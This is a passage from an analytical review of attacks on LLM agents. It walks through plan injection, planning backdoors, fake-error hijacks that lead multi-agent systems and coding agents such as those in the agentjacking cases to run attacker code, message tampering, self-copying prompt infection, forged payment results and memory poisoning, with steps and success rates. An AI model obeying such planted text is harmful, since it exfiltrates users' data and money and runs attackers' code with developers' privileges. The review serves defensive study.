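*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about actions. It combines 84 user tasks adapted from AgentDojo, including one that changes a rent payment to $1,200, with attacks to make 1,680 cases. Ordinary code checks whether the harmful action took place or the private information leaked. Attacks succeeded more often when added to the planner's first input than when added to messages to and from the executor. The attacker in these tests can write inside the system, which outsiders usually can't, but the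 comparison supports the idea that an early change to the plan helps an attacker more than a later change to one step.

An attacker can also change the plan through the descriptions of available agents. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) studies planners that assign work based on what each agent's description claims. One of its attacks, agent exclusion, leads the planner to leave agents out of the plan, and it worked on all six planner models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5. On OWL, an existing multi-agent system, it reduced the share of tasks completed correctly from 68.6% to 46.0%. Tool names and descriptions present a similar problem, as *SPA* (2026) points out, because the planner normally reads them before it chooses any steps. Finalizing the plan before the agent opens an untrusted email would not help if the planner had already read a false description.

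### When the agent reads the plan again

A stored plan gives the attacker a second opportunity. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues test this in *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) on two open-source agents that operate a web browser. All four researchers had worked on the earlier study of false memories in ElizaOS agents.

Agent-E, one of the two, is a planner-executor design whose executor is a browsing agent. After each step, the planner checks progress against its plan and revises the plan if necessary. It starts every session afresh, so a false history from last week could not affect it. But within a session the planner depends on the stored plan, which Patlan and colleagues add to their earlier description of an agent's context:

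c_{i,t} = (p_i, d_{i,t}, k, h_{i,t}, P_i)

Here P_i is the plan for session i (not the planner P above), and the other parts are the request, external data, fixed knowledge and history, as before. Plan injection changes only the plan:

c* = (p_i, d_{i,t}, k, h_{i,t}, P_i ⊕ δ_P)

where δ_P is the attacker's added step or steps. The other agent, Browser-use, has no separate plan. It chooses one step at a time from the user's goal and the record of what it has done, so the researchers added their text to that record instead.

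The researchers tried adding three kinds of injection to the agent's plan. An unrelated injection has nothing to do with the request, such as a step in a recipe search that sends the user's address to an outside site. A task-aligned injection stays on topic, for example by recommending a particular grocery app for the ingredients. A chained injection adds steps that lead from the request to the attacker's goal, each giving a plausible reason for the next. In the recipe search, the agent might look for restaurants that serve the dish, then look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and finally submit the address to the attacker's site.

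Like the rest of the context, the plan doesn't record who wrote what, so the planner can only check whether a step is relevant to the user's goal. A step unrelated to recipes fails this check, but one about restaurants passes, as it should, because a helpful planner might well have suggested it. By the time the plan calls for the address, the earlier steps have given a reason to need it.

### What the plan injection results show

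Patlan and colleagues ran Agent-E on four types of task, with 15 examples of each and five runs per example. GPT-4o did the planning and GPT-4o-mini operated the browser. The results depended heavily on the type of task:

- Opinion questions, such as which technology product has been most influential: 70.7% for unrelated injections and 94.7% for task-aligned ones
- Advertisements: 78.7% for task-aligned injections
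- Factual questions: 0% for unrelated injections and 18.7% for task-aligned ones
- Sending private data to an outside site: 0% for unrelated injections, 35.6% for task-aligned ones and 53.3% for chained ones

The relevance test thus works less consistently than the explanation suggests. It failed to stop most unrelated injections on opinion questions, and it stopped most task-aligned injections when private data was at risk. The agent can also check a false step against facts, which it can't do on an opinion question because there is no wrong answer. The 94.7% success rate is one of the least alarming results in the paper, though the most striking, because success only meant that the agent repeated a planted opinion.

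According to the abstract, chaining increased the success rate of privacy attacks by 17.7%. The rate rose from 35.6% to 53.3%, so the increase is 17.7 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms. The sample is small. Fifteen examples with five runs each should give 75 runs, but no whole number of successes out of 75 gives 35.6%. That rate would fit 16 successes in 45 runs, in which case chaining added eight successes.

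A second experiment compared plan injection with ordinary prompt injection, using 45 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of multi-step tasks on real websites. The attacker always wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. Patlan and colleagues then warned the agents against misusing their tools and, as in the ElizaOS study, put text from web pages inside tags. Prompt injection then succeeded far less often, even when the attacker's text appeared in every page the agent retrieved. A single chained injection, made when the planner wrote its first plan, still succeeded in 46% of cases on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use, which lacks the relevance test.

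Tags had already failed against planted memories. In this experiment, the tags enclosed web pages and the altered plan was outside them, so the experiment doesn't show that plans are inherently harder to protect.

The paper's best-known figure, "up to 3x", is less clear. In the abstract, it compares plan injection with similar prompt-based attacks, but in the list of contributions, it compares chained injections with unrelated ones. The second comparison fits the Browser-use results, 63% against 19%. These figures all come from 2024 models. Patlan and colleagues mention early signs that models with stronger reasoning resist the attacks better, so the rates may be lower today.

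### How an attacker could write to a stored plan

Patlan and colleagues call their attacker restricted because it can change the stored context but not the request, the web pages or the agent's code. This access is still unusually powerful, because far fewer people can write to a running agent's memory than can put text on a web page. In the WebVoyager experiment, the attacker also needed to read the context, because a model wrote each injection to suit what the agent had done so far.

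The paper suggests that an attacker could get this access through unprotected storage on the user's device, a cloud service that stores the agent's context, or a compromised browser extension. It also cites a DeepSeek database containing chat contexts and access tokens that researchers found open to the public in 2025. That incident shows that companies do leave stored context exposed, but it is not an example of anyone altering a plan. Agent-E's plan lasts for only one session, so the attacker would have to change it while the agent was working. A browser extension that can rewrite the plan may also be able to read the user's address without the agent's help. Direct plan injection is most valuable to an attacker who can reach the storage but not the user's accounts, such as an intruder at the cloud service.

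*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) assumes a more typical attacker, who can place text in tool results, tool descriptions, memory, files and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads when needed), but cannot change the software's own record of events or send messages as the agent. Under these assumptions, the risk depends largely on where the developer stores the plan. The attacker cannot reach a plan that the software holds privately, but may be able to reach one that the agent saves as a file.

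An attacker might also get a step into the plan without any access to storage. Suppose Agent-E visits a hostile page and the browsing agent includes the page's suggestion in its report. The planner reads the report, revises the plan and stores the suggestion as a step. This is probably the most realistic route, but the experiments don't measure it end to end. The overall risk is the probability that the suggestion enters the plan multiplied by the probability that the agent then carries it out. Patlan and colleagues wrote to the plan directly, which sets the first probability to one, so their 46% is an estimate of the second.

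### Planning backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) pointed out that a backdoor in an agent can change an intermediate step instead of the final output, which makes the backdoor harder to notice. An attacker can create one by training the model on altered records of an agent at work. According to *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the trigger can be something in the agent's surroundings, such as a certain file in a folder, rather than part of the user's request. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) sorts these attacks by whether they enter through planning, memory or tools, and follows their effects from one stage to the next.

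Training the model is not always necessary. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, introduced a planning backdoor that works through examples. An agent's standing instructions may include a few model plans, each with a task q, steps p_1 to p_r and a final action a. The attacker supplies altered ones:

d̃ = [q̃, p_1, …, p_r, p*, ã]

The task q̃ contains a trigger phrase, p* is an extra step, and ã is a call to the attacker's tool. The model learns from these examples to associate the phrase with the extra step. It then tends to add that step to its plan when a request contains the phrase, and should plan normally otherwise.

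This attack requires even more access than plan injection. The attacker must control part of the standing instructions, add a tool to the agent's list and get the trigger into the user's request. Zhang and colleagues argue that this could happen when a company buys its prompts from a freelancer or uses an outside service to improve them. If the instructions ordered the extra step every time, the company might discover it in testing. With a trigger, the agent behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the phrase.

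Across 13 models, the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for GPT-4o, 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 8% of ordinary tasks without an attack, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them, so its low rate is better evidence of resistance. The test was simple, with five agents, two tasks each and simulated tools that took no arguments. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool, so the 100% rate for GPT-4o shows that the examples could reliably add a step to its plan, but not that GPT-4o could have filled in the details of a fraudulent payment.

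## False reports between steps and between agents

When a step fails, the orchestrator decides how to recover based on a report from the agent that attempted it. An attacker who can insert a false failure into that report may therefore be able to choose the system's next action without editing the plan.

### Why an error changes the route

A wrong amount in the mail agent's report changes only one value in the rent payment. If the mail agent instead falsely reports that the landlord's invoice won't open, the orchestrator has to respond, perhaps by retrying, requesting another copy, or calling an agent with different tools. The false report can therefore bring in an agent that the task never needed.

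Ordinary programs also depend on error reports, but their possible responses are more limited. A program typically receives an error code from a fixed list, and its developer has written a response to each code, so a forged code can only trigger one of those responses. An orchestrator built on a language model reads the error as prose and works out a remedy. Error messages often suggest a remedy, and following it is usually sensible, so an attacker who forges a message can include a harmful suggestion that the orchestrator may follow.

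The orchestrator can't easily check the report because it never saw the invoice, and opening the invoice would expose the orchestrator to any hostile text inside. If it ignored all failure reports, it would never recover from a real failure. Checking that each action serves the user's task may not stop the attack either, because repairing a failed step does serve the task.

### One hijacked run

Triedman and colleagues built their control-flow hijacking attack on false errors of this kind. In general terms, a run goes as follows:

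1. The user asks the system to work on a file, and the orchestrator tells a file agent to read it.
2. The file contains text that looks like an error message. It claims that the real contents are unavailable until someone runs a certain piece of code.
3. The file agent reports this error to the orchestrator as the outcome of its own attempt.
4. The orchestrator treats the step as failed and passes the code to an agent that can run it.
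5. That agent runs the code, which is the attacker's.

The message stays much the same from step 2 to step 5, but its apparent author changes. It comes from a stranger in the file, from another agent in the report, and from the orchestrator when it reaches the code-running agent as an assignment. Each agent does roughly what its developer built it to do, including the code-running agent, whose job is to carry out the orchestrator's assignments.

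Triedman and colleagues define the hijack on the action trace. Suppose a clean run would produce the trace (a_1, …, a_n), and the system processes the hostile file at step k. One way to write the hijacked trace is

(a_1, …, a_k, b_{k+1}, …, b_m)

where each a is an agent invocation or tool call that belongs to the user's task, and each b is one that the attacker has brought about. The two traces agree up to step k. After that they can differ in every action and in length. In the run above, the first b is the orchestrator's call to the code-running agent. A person reading the log would see an orchestrator call on one of its own agents after an error, which also happens in honest runs.

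Such a run does the most damage when it ends in code execution, because the attacker is no longer limited to the tools the developer provided. Running the code in a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine, limits the damage, but the attacker can still steal whatever data the container holds.

### How often it worked

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. They ran each variant ten times. For comparison, they tried conventional prompt injections and direct requests for the harmful action, which show whether a system would refuse if the user's intention were plain.

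With GPT-4o, web-based attacks led to malicious code running in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. The rate was 100% for some combinations of model and orchestrator.

Triedman and colleagues appear to have swapped the averages across models for web redirects and local files under AutoGen's three orchestrators. They report averages of 58%, 64% and 58% for attacks through web redirects, but their results for individual models average about 67%, 70% and 77%. If they did swap the averages, the web attack was the more effective one under all three orchestrators, by 6 to 19 percentage points. This is worse for users, since publishing a web page is much easier than putting a file on a stranger's computer.

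Ten runs leave a wide margin of error for any single variant. If seven of the ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and if all ten succeed, its lower bound is still only about 69%. The averages are more precise because they combine more runs. The models' age is a bigger limitation, because both families date from 2024 and current models resist ordinary injection much better. It is unclear whether that resistance extends to these hijacks, since they succeeded on systems where ordinary injection almost never did.

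### Refusals that go no further

In some of these runs, an individual agent recognised the content as unsafe or refused to act on it, but the system ran the code anyway because no agent passed the warning on. This is the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to judge a system by testing its agents.

A refusal protects a user who has only one agent, because the model that refuses is also the one that would have acted. In the hijacked run, the file agent was never going to run the code, so its refusal doesn't stop the attack unless it also makes the orchestrator stop. The orchestrator asked for the contents of a file, and the file agent can answer that request by reporting that it could not provide them, without mentioning that the file looked like an attack. An orchestrator that receives only the failure will look for another way to finish the task.

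Suppose the file agent spots the danger in 90% of runs but mentions it in only a third of the reports that follow. The orchestrator then receives a warning in only 30% of runs. A test of the file agent alone would accurately record a 90% detection rate, but that figure would be badly misleading about the system.

One remedy is to track untrusted data in software instead of relying on agents to mention the danger. *SafeFlow* (2026) marks data from untrusted sources and keeps the mark when one agent delegates work or sends a message to another. It holds back sensitive actions until it has checked the whole path from the source to the action. The mark would reach the code-running agent even if every report along the way omitted the warning.

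### False errors for coding agents

A false error can also work on an agent that has no orchestrator. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection against rogue agents, described such an attack in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* and named it agentjacking. The attack targets developers who have connected a coding agent to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside services.

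Websites that use Sentry carry a public key so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key only permits writing, and Sentry considers it safe to publish. But anyone can copy it and report a fake error with a false "resolution" that looks like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks an AI agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent reads the advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. The public key did little harm when only people read the errors, since a developer could notice that a suggested fix made no sense, but it lets attackers send instructions to an agent that reads the errors and can run code.

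Tenet found 2,388 organizations with keys that an attacker could use to send them a false error, but this count doesn't show how many of them let an agent act on Sentry's reports. In controlled tests, Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on planted errors. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Forkast gives the same 85% for Claude Code alone, so it isn't clear which agents the figure covers. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result.

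Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter but no broader fix, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. A filter can catch text that resembles known attacks, but it can't verify whether a reported crash happened. CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

### One agent vouching for another

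In August 2026, Tenet presented a second group of attacks, called GhostJacking, at the DEF CON security conference. One of them closely resembles the run with the file agent. It exploits Seer, Sentry's AI agent for analysing errors. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that Seer reads the planted error and presents the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor, the developer's coding agent, trusts the finding and runs the malicious code. Seer has the same role as the file agent, but it belongs to another company and the developer can't inspect how it reached its conclusion.

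This is the nearest 2026 counterpart to the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, but it is a demonstration with no success rate. SC Media reports a 90% success rate for Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, but that figure is for a different attack that needs only one agent. In that attack, the security service Cloudflare blocks a suspicious web request and logs it, including the attacker's text. When an analyst asks the agent to review the log, the agent changes the company's domain settings as a supposed fix, which sends the company's traffic to the attacker. Tenet gives the rate as nine times out of ten in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, so there may have been as few as ten attempts.

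SecurityWeek also reports that Tenet developed one of its attacks by having one AI session attack another. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, until the attack worked. An attacker can practise this way on a private copy of a coding agent. The victim may then face only the final version, so a low success rate for first attempts is less reassuring than it seems.

### Whether this is a new class of attack

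Tenet calls agentjacking a new class of attack, and Triedman and colleagues say the same of control-flow hijacking, but others are less convinced. The security company Trail of Bits reproduced the multi-agent attack and wrote in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) that it "can be seen as a variant of prompt injection". Muncaster likewise compares agentjacking to an indirect injection.

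The hijack succeeded where ordinary injections failed, and even when an agent had recognised the danger, which supports treating it as a separate class of attack. A developer could test each agent for injection, find nothing wrong, and still have a vulnerable system.

The comparison with ordinary injection is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hijack both used a false error instead of an open command and passed through several agents. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same false error to a single agent that can both read files and run code. Agentjacking comes close to that experiment, since a single coding agent reads a false error and runs the code, apparently most of the time. If Tenet's figures are roughly right, much of the attack's success comes from presenting an instruction as a technical problem, which is a form of indirect injection.

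The relay can still fail in a way a single agent can't, because a warning can get lost between the agent that notices the danger and the agent that acts. "A variant of prompt injection" is probably the better description of how the attack gets in, but it is a poor guide to testing, which has to cover the whole group.

Trail of Bits reaches a similar practical conclusion despite its choice of label. Its main demonstration, on Google's Agent Development Kit, has an orchestrator, a web agent and a code-running agent. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the hostile page leads the web agent to delegate directly to the code-running agent. This is closer to ordinary injection than the run with the file agent, because the web agent itself makes the harmful call and the orchestrator doesn't have to act on a report. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the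 attack works on another framework but not how often it succeeds.

In another demonstration, a model screens everything from the web, but the attack gets past it because the attack text is in the link the user pastes in. Trail of Bits argues from such cases that security checks belong in the layer that coordinates the agents, not inside one of them. It suggests attaching a record of sources to each input, extending that record as the input moves between agents, and having software outside the model block any handover the record doesn't justify.

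### Changing messages on the way

In all these cases, the agent itself wrote the message that misled the next one. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who interferes with messages after an agent has sent them. The attacker can read and manipulate what one victim agent receives, but can't change any agent, tool or other message. The attacker knows the task but not the models or how the agents connect. Such an attack might happen if the agents run on different servers and communicate over an insecure network.

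The attacker uses a language model of its own. At each exchange t, this model A writes a new instruction for the victim:

I^t = A(I^{t−1}, M^t, G)

where I^{t−1} is its previous instruction, M^t is the set of messages it has just intercepted and G is the attacker's goal. Because M^t shows how the other agents have responded, the attacker can adjust the argument as the conversation develops.

He and colleagues tried to make the system either refuse to help or produce a particular wrong output. In multiple-choice tests, the wrong output was an answer letter moved four places along the alphabet. In programming tasks, it was a program with an extra function that scans the user's file names. They arranged the agents in a chain, a tree, a complete network in which every agent receives messages from every other, and a random network. The table gives success rates for the wrong outputs with the AutoGen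 framework and GPT-4o.

| Task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Physics questions | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |

The extra function was easier to get accepted than the wrong letter, probably because a program with an extra function still does what the user asked. On AutoGen, attempts to make the system refuse succeeded in 66% to 96% of cases.

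A test by He and colleagues suggests that the victim's closeness to the final decision may matter more than the shape of the network. On the biology questions, moving the attack in the complete network from the second speaker to the third raised the success rate from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the chain's rate. In the tree, moving it from a lower agent to the one above raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. The chain had only three agents, and the victim's message went straight to the one that gave the final answer. He and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable and that discussion gives honest agents a chance to object, but an honest agent can object only if it speaks after the false message.

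Some of the paper's numbers conflict. For the second framework, Camel, the biology results for the tree and the complete network are swapped between tables. He et al. also attribute the 43.9% to an attacker using GPT-3.5 Turbo and give 57.9% for one using GPT-4o, although the attacker was supposed to use GPT-4o in the main experiments. The large differences hold despite these errors, but the small ones are weak evidence.

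The attack was much more successful against MetaGPT than against ChatDev, two existing systems for writing software. MetaGPT passes work down a chain of roles, and the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever role the attacker chose. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or the chief product officer, and it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases through the chief technology officer or the programmer. He et al. explain that ChatDev specifies the goal and output of every phase, so an agent working on requirements has no opportunity to add code. MetaGPT's product manager also works before any coding starts, yet attacks through that role succeeded at least 90% of the time, which supports their explanation.

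Digital signatures would largely stop an attacker who only controls the network, because the receiving agent could tell that someone had changed the message. They wouldn't stop the false error in the file, because the file agent's signature on its own report would be genuine.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A false report normally has to persuade one agent at a time, and it may be lost when an agent summarises it. Prompt infection avoids this by telling each agent to copy the malicious instruction into whatever it writes next. For example, a reading agent might pick up the instruction from a document and pass it to a database agent. The database agent adds private records and passes both to a coding agent, which sends the records to an outside server. The attacker needs to reach only the first agent and can then use whatever access the later agents have.

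How far the instruction spreads depends on how reliably agents copy it and how many others they write to. In a chain of four agents where each handover succeeds 80% of the time, the instruction reaches the last agent in 0.8³, or about 51%, of runs. If each agent writes to three others and each recipient picks up the instruction half the time, every infected agent infects 1.5 more on average, and the number grows until no new agents are left to infect. In 2024 tests, as in the first AgentDojo experiments, more capable models made the attack worse, because an infected GPT-4o carried out the instructions more precisely than weaker models did.

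Loops between agents can have a similar effect even when the instruction doesn't copy itself. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, a hostile web page leads the system's code-running agent to create a second page. The web agent reads that page as new input and can call the code-running agent again. Because the second page comes from the user's own machine, blocking the original website would not remove it.

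### Forged tool results

A user can also be the attacker, by giving an agent a false account of its own earlier steps. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a demonstration by the security company Akamai, describes an attempt to get a flight without paying. The travel agent, Varda, must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. The attacker learns this rule by asking borderline questions and studying the refusals, then finds out what a genuine payment result looks like. The attacker then puts a forged result into the conversation, and Varda treats the payment step as complete and goes straight to the booking.

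In the rent example's notation for the context, the attacker writes in p, the user's prompt, but the model mistakes the text for h, its history. A monitor could catch the missing step by comparing the booking with the software's own log, which would contain no payment call. It would get the wrong answer if it instead asked the model whether the customer had paid.

Varda is an invented agent, so the demonstration does not show how often real travel-booking agents fail in this way. Varda's booking tool requires a transaction number from the payment system, so the attack also depends on the booking service accepting a forged number unchecked. Amit recommends that every such service verify its inputs independently. A booking service that looked up the forged number would find no payment.

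## Poisoned memory that steers later tasks

Most of the attacks described so far last only as long as the run they enter. Attacks through long-term memory, a store of facts and preferences that an agent keeps between sessions, can last longer because text the agent saves once can return to the model in any later session.

For each new task, an agent with memory reads the entries that seem relevant, uses them to plan, acts, and saves what it has learned. Suppose a forged email tells an agent that pays a user's rent that the landlord has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number. The next month, with no further action by the attacker, the agent reads the entry, transfers the rent to that account, and records a successful payment to the landlord. The month after, it finds two entries that agree, and the second records a transfer the agent did make. If the user deletes only the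 first entry, the second may be enough to keep the payments going to the wrong account.

### Stored, retrieved and acted on

A planted entry does harm only if the agent stores it, the memory system retrieves it for a later task, and the agent then acts on it. Call the probability of storage s, the probability of retrieval once stored r, and the probability of action once retrieved a. The chance that the attack changes one particular later task is s × r × a. Over n later tasks, the entry has to get into memory only once, but it has a new chance of retrieval and action each time. If the later tasks are independent, the risk builds up as it does over the steps of a single run, and the chance that the attack changes at least one task is

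s × (1 − (1 − ra)^n)

With s = 50% and ra = 30%, the agent has a 15% chance of misdirecting any one rent payment. Over twelve monthly payments, the chance that it misdirects at least one is 49%, just under s. If the agent did store the entry, it will misdirect an average of 3.6 of the twelve payments.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) separately measured the three stages of what they call sleeper memory poisoning. Their attacker controls a document, web page or code repository that the user asks an assistant to process, but cannot see the memory or take part in the later session. They used an automated search to find a reusable template for the planted text and tested it on 700 pairs of documents and goals. The table gives results for goals involving an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files. In these tests, the model wrote its own memories, and the later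 task was related to the planted entry.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differ mainly in the first column. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the entry, but when the researchers put one into its memory, it acted on it more often than not. A resistant model could therefore still cause harm if it shared a memory with a weaker one. (The paper's introduction describes the 60–89% range as a retrieval rate, but it is the rate of acting after retrieval.)

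For unrelated tasks, the memory system retrieved the entry only 13% to 18% of the time. The full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.4 gives 79%, which is higher than any measured success rate, so the formula doesn't fully describe how the stages combine.

The software around the model also affects how often the attack gets its entry into memory. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, the storage rate for GPT-5.5 fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. On the public web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, the attack planted its entry in 24 of 25 attempts on each, but Pulipaka and colleagues chose those attempts from attacks that had already worked.

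### An entry that stays dormant

An agent can store an instruction without obeying it, and a test can easily fail to separate the two. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, ran agents through four sessions, clearing the conversation between them. In the first, the agent searched company documents for compliance rules and saved what it found, including a false rule requiring copies of outgoing email to be sent to the attacker. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

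An earlier version of the paper reported that leading models often stored the false rule but rarely acted on it. Leong has withdrawn that claim because a software bug had made the memory tool save a one-word label instead of the rule, so the agent later had nothing to obey. GPT-5.1 sent the email to the attacker in 10 of 10 runs with the bug fixed, and in none when the bug was put back the same day.

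Leong repeated the experiment in October 2026 on 29 hosted models. Seven sent the attacker an email in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in their memory in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs. The user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content for it, and these three models sent almost no email to anyone, so the result doesn't show that they resist the attack. When Leong supplied the content and asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

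The wording of the stored entry seems to explain much of the difference. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, the attacker received the email in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain forwarding rule. The attacker received nothing in the other 23 runs, where memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no record of the address. Counting only calls to the save tool would have misclassified some of those warnings as successful poisoning.

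There is still some evidence that an agent can store a rule without obeying it. Haiku 4.5 stored a plain rule in 12 of the 20 follow-up runs and followed it in six. Only three of the 20 runs ended without any email, so in at least three runs the agent had the rule and sent the email but left the attacker out. That is a small number, and Leong changed both the content and the request to send, so the follow-up can't show which change activated the dormant entries.

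### MEMFLOW and the choice of tools

Xu and colleagues measured how a stored entry changes an agent's action trace. Their test framework, MEMFLOW, first uses one ordinary message to lead the agent to save a rule, such as a preference for a particular tool. It then clears the conversation, gives the agent a series of harmless tasks, lets it retrieve from the poisoned memory, and checks each trace against the safety policy. The success rate is the share of harmless tasks in which the trace breaks the policy.

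For each of two popular developer frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, the researchers sampled 36 real tools and made risky variants of them. In most of the override tests, the system prompt told the agent to prefer the safe tool, and the risky tool's own description labelled it harmful. With retrieval on, the results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

- Override (the agent used a risky tool): 91.7% to 100%
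- Order (the agent broke a required sequence of steps): 52.8% to 69.4%
- Spread to tasks of other kinds: 97.2% to 100%
- Persistence over many later tasks: 100%
- Relapse after the user corrected the agent: 100%

The percentages are consistent with 36 trials per setting, so 91.7% would be 33 successes and 52.8% would be 19. The abstract's claim that over 90% of trials are generally vulnerable doesn't hold for the order attacks.

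The system prompt also instructed the agents to follow user preferences stored in memory, strictly in one setting and loosely in another, so the developer's instructions conflicted once memory contained a preference for the risky tool. The agents nearly always followed the preference, and loosening the instruction made little difference. This is a realistic way to build a personal assistant, but the rates might be lower without such an instruction.

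### Whether memory caused the deviation

Xu and colleagues support their method with a theorem: if the conversation history is empty and the trace still breaks the policy, the cause must be memory. The probability of a trace τ depends on the task x, the conversation history H and whatever the agent retrieves from its memory M:

P(τ | x, H, retrieved(M))

Clearing the conversation removes H. The task is harmless by design, so only the retrieved memory is left to explain a violation.

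The proof also assumes that the model follows the safe policy unless something pushes it away, and most of the argument rests on this assumption. A careless rent agent might sometimes pay before checking the payee, even with an empty history and a clean memory. The theorem would blame memory for every such mistake. What the planted entry adds is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(violation | poisoned memory) − P(violation | clean memory)

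If 25 of 36 runs broke the required order with the planted entry and nine did so without it, the entry would account for only 16 of the 25 violations. The experiment therefore needs control runs with clean memory as well as a cleared conversation.

MEMFLOW includes a similar control. With retrieval switched off, the entry stayed in the store but the agent couldn't read it, and the rates for override, order, spread and persistence all fell to zero on every model. This is good evidence that the agents behaved safely without retrieved memory, but it doesn't show how they would behave with retrieval on and only genuine entries in memory. A violation traced to memory also doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it, because a genuine entry could cause one too, for instance if a user really did prefer the risky tool.

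The relapse result has the weakest support. Those tests ran in a single conversation, so the attacker's message may still have been in the history while the user corrected the agent, and the results include no run with retrieval off. By the theorem's reasoning, the 100% can't be attributed to memory alone.

### Who can write to the memory

The attacker in MEMFLOW talks to the agent, which can harm other people when the agent serves several users, as many do. Patlan and colleagues demonstrated this on ElizaOS, whose agents can share one memory across platforms and users. The attacker sends the agent a Discord message that contains planted instructions and ends with a harmless question. The agent answers only the question but saves the whole message. Later, another user asks the same agent on X to transfer some cryptocurrency. The agent retrieves the shared history and sends the money to the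 attacker's address.

The second user's request contains nothing suspicious, so a filter on X would not have caught anything. The example shows that this attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often it succeeds.

MINJA, an attack from 2025, also plants records through ordinary queries. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MINJA needs a fairly complex series of exchanges and that its records take effect when a later user's query contains a particular term. Xu and colleagues add that such records can reinforce themselves as the agent accumulates corrupted examples. The attacker must still be able to talk to the victim's agent, which is easy if the agent is shared, but a private assistant would normally require the user's login.

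Tian and colleagues reduced the series to a single exchange. Their planted message has two parts. The first covers a topic broadly, so that the memory system retrieves the message whenever someone asks about that topic. The second is a short string, found by automated search, that pushes the model towards a fixed answer wherever the string appears in a long context. They tested this mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on MemoryOS, a memory system that stores conversations by topic.

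The memory system retrieved the message for 61.4% of first queries on the topic, but for only 35.4% of queries across the first 50. Once retrieved, the message produced the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time. Overall, the attack succeeded in 35.6% of queries, and in 18.1% on a second memory system, MemGPT. The attacker needed full access to a copy of the model to find the string, and a string found for the 7B model failed completely on the 3B and 14B versions. A string optimized for two sizes together worked on the 14B version 64.2% of the time after retrieval. These attacks change what the model writes, not which tools it calls, so they are weaker evidence about workflows than MEMFLOW.

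An outsider may be able to poison an agent's memory without talking to the agent directly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that arrives by email. In one example, the email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim and, when later asked to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% of the attacks took effect later. The high storage rate is unsurprising because an agent of this kind automatically turns every incoming email into a memory.

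### Why a filter can't simply spot the bad entry

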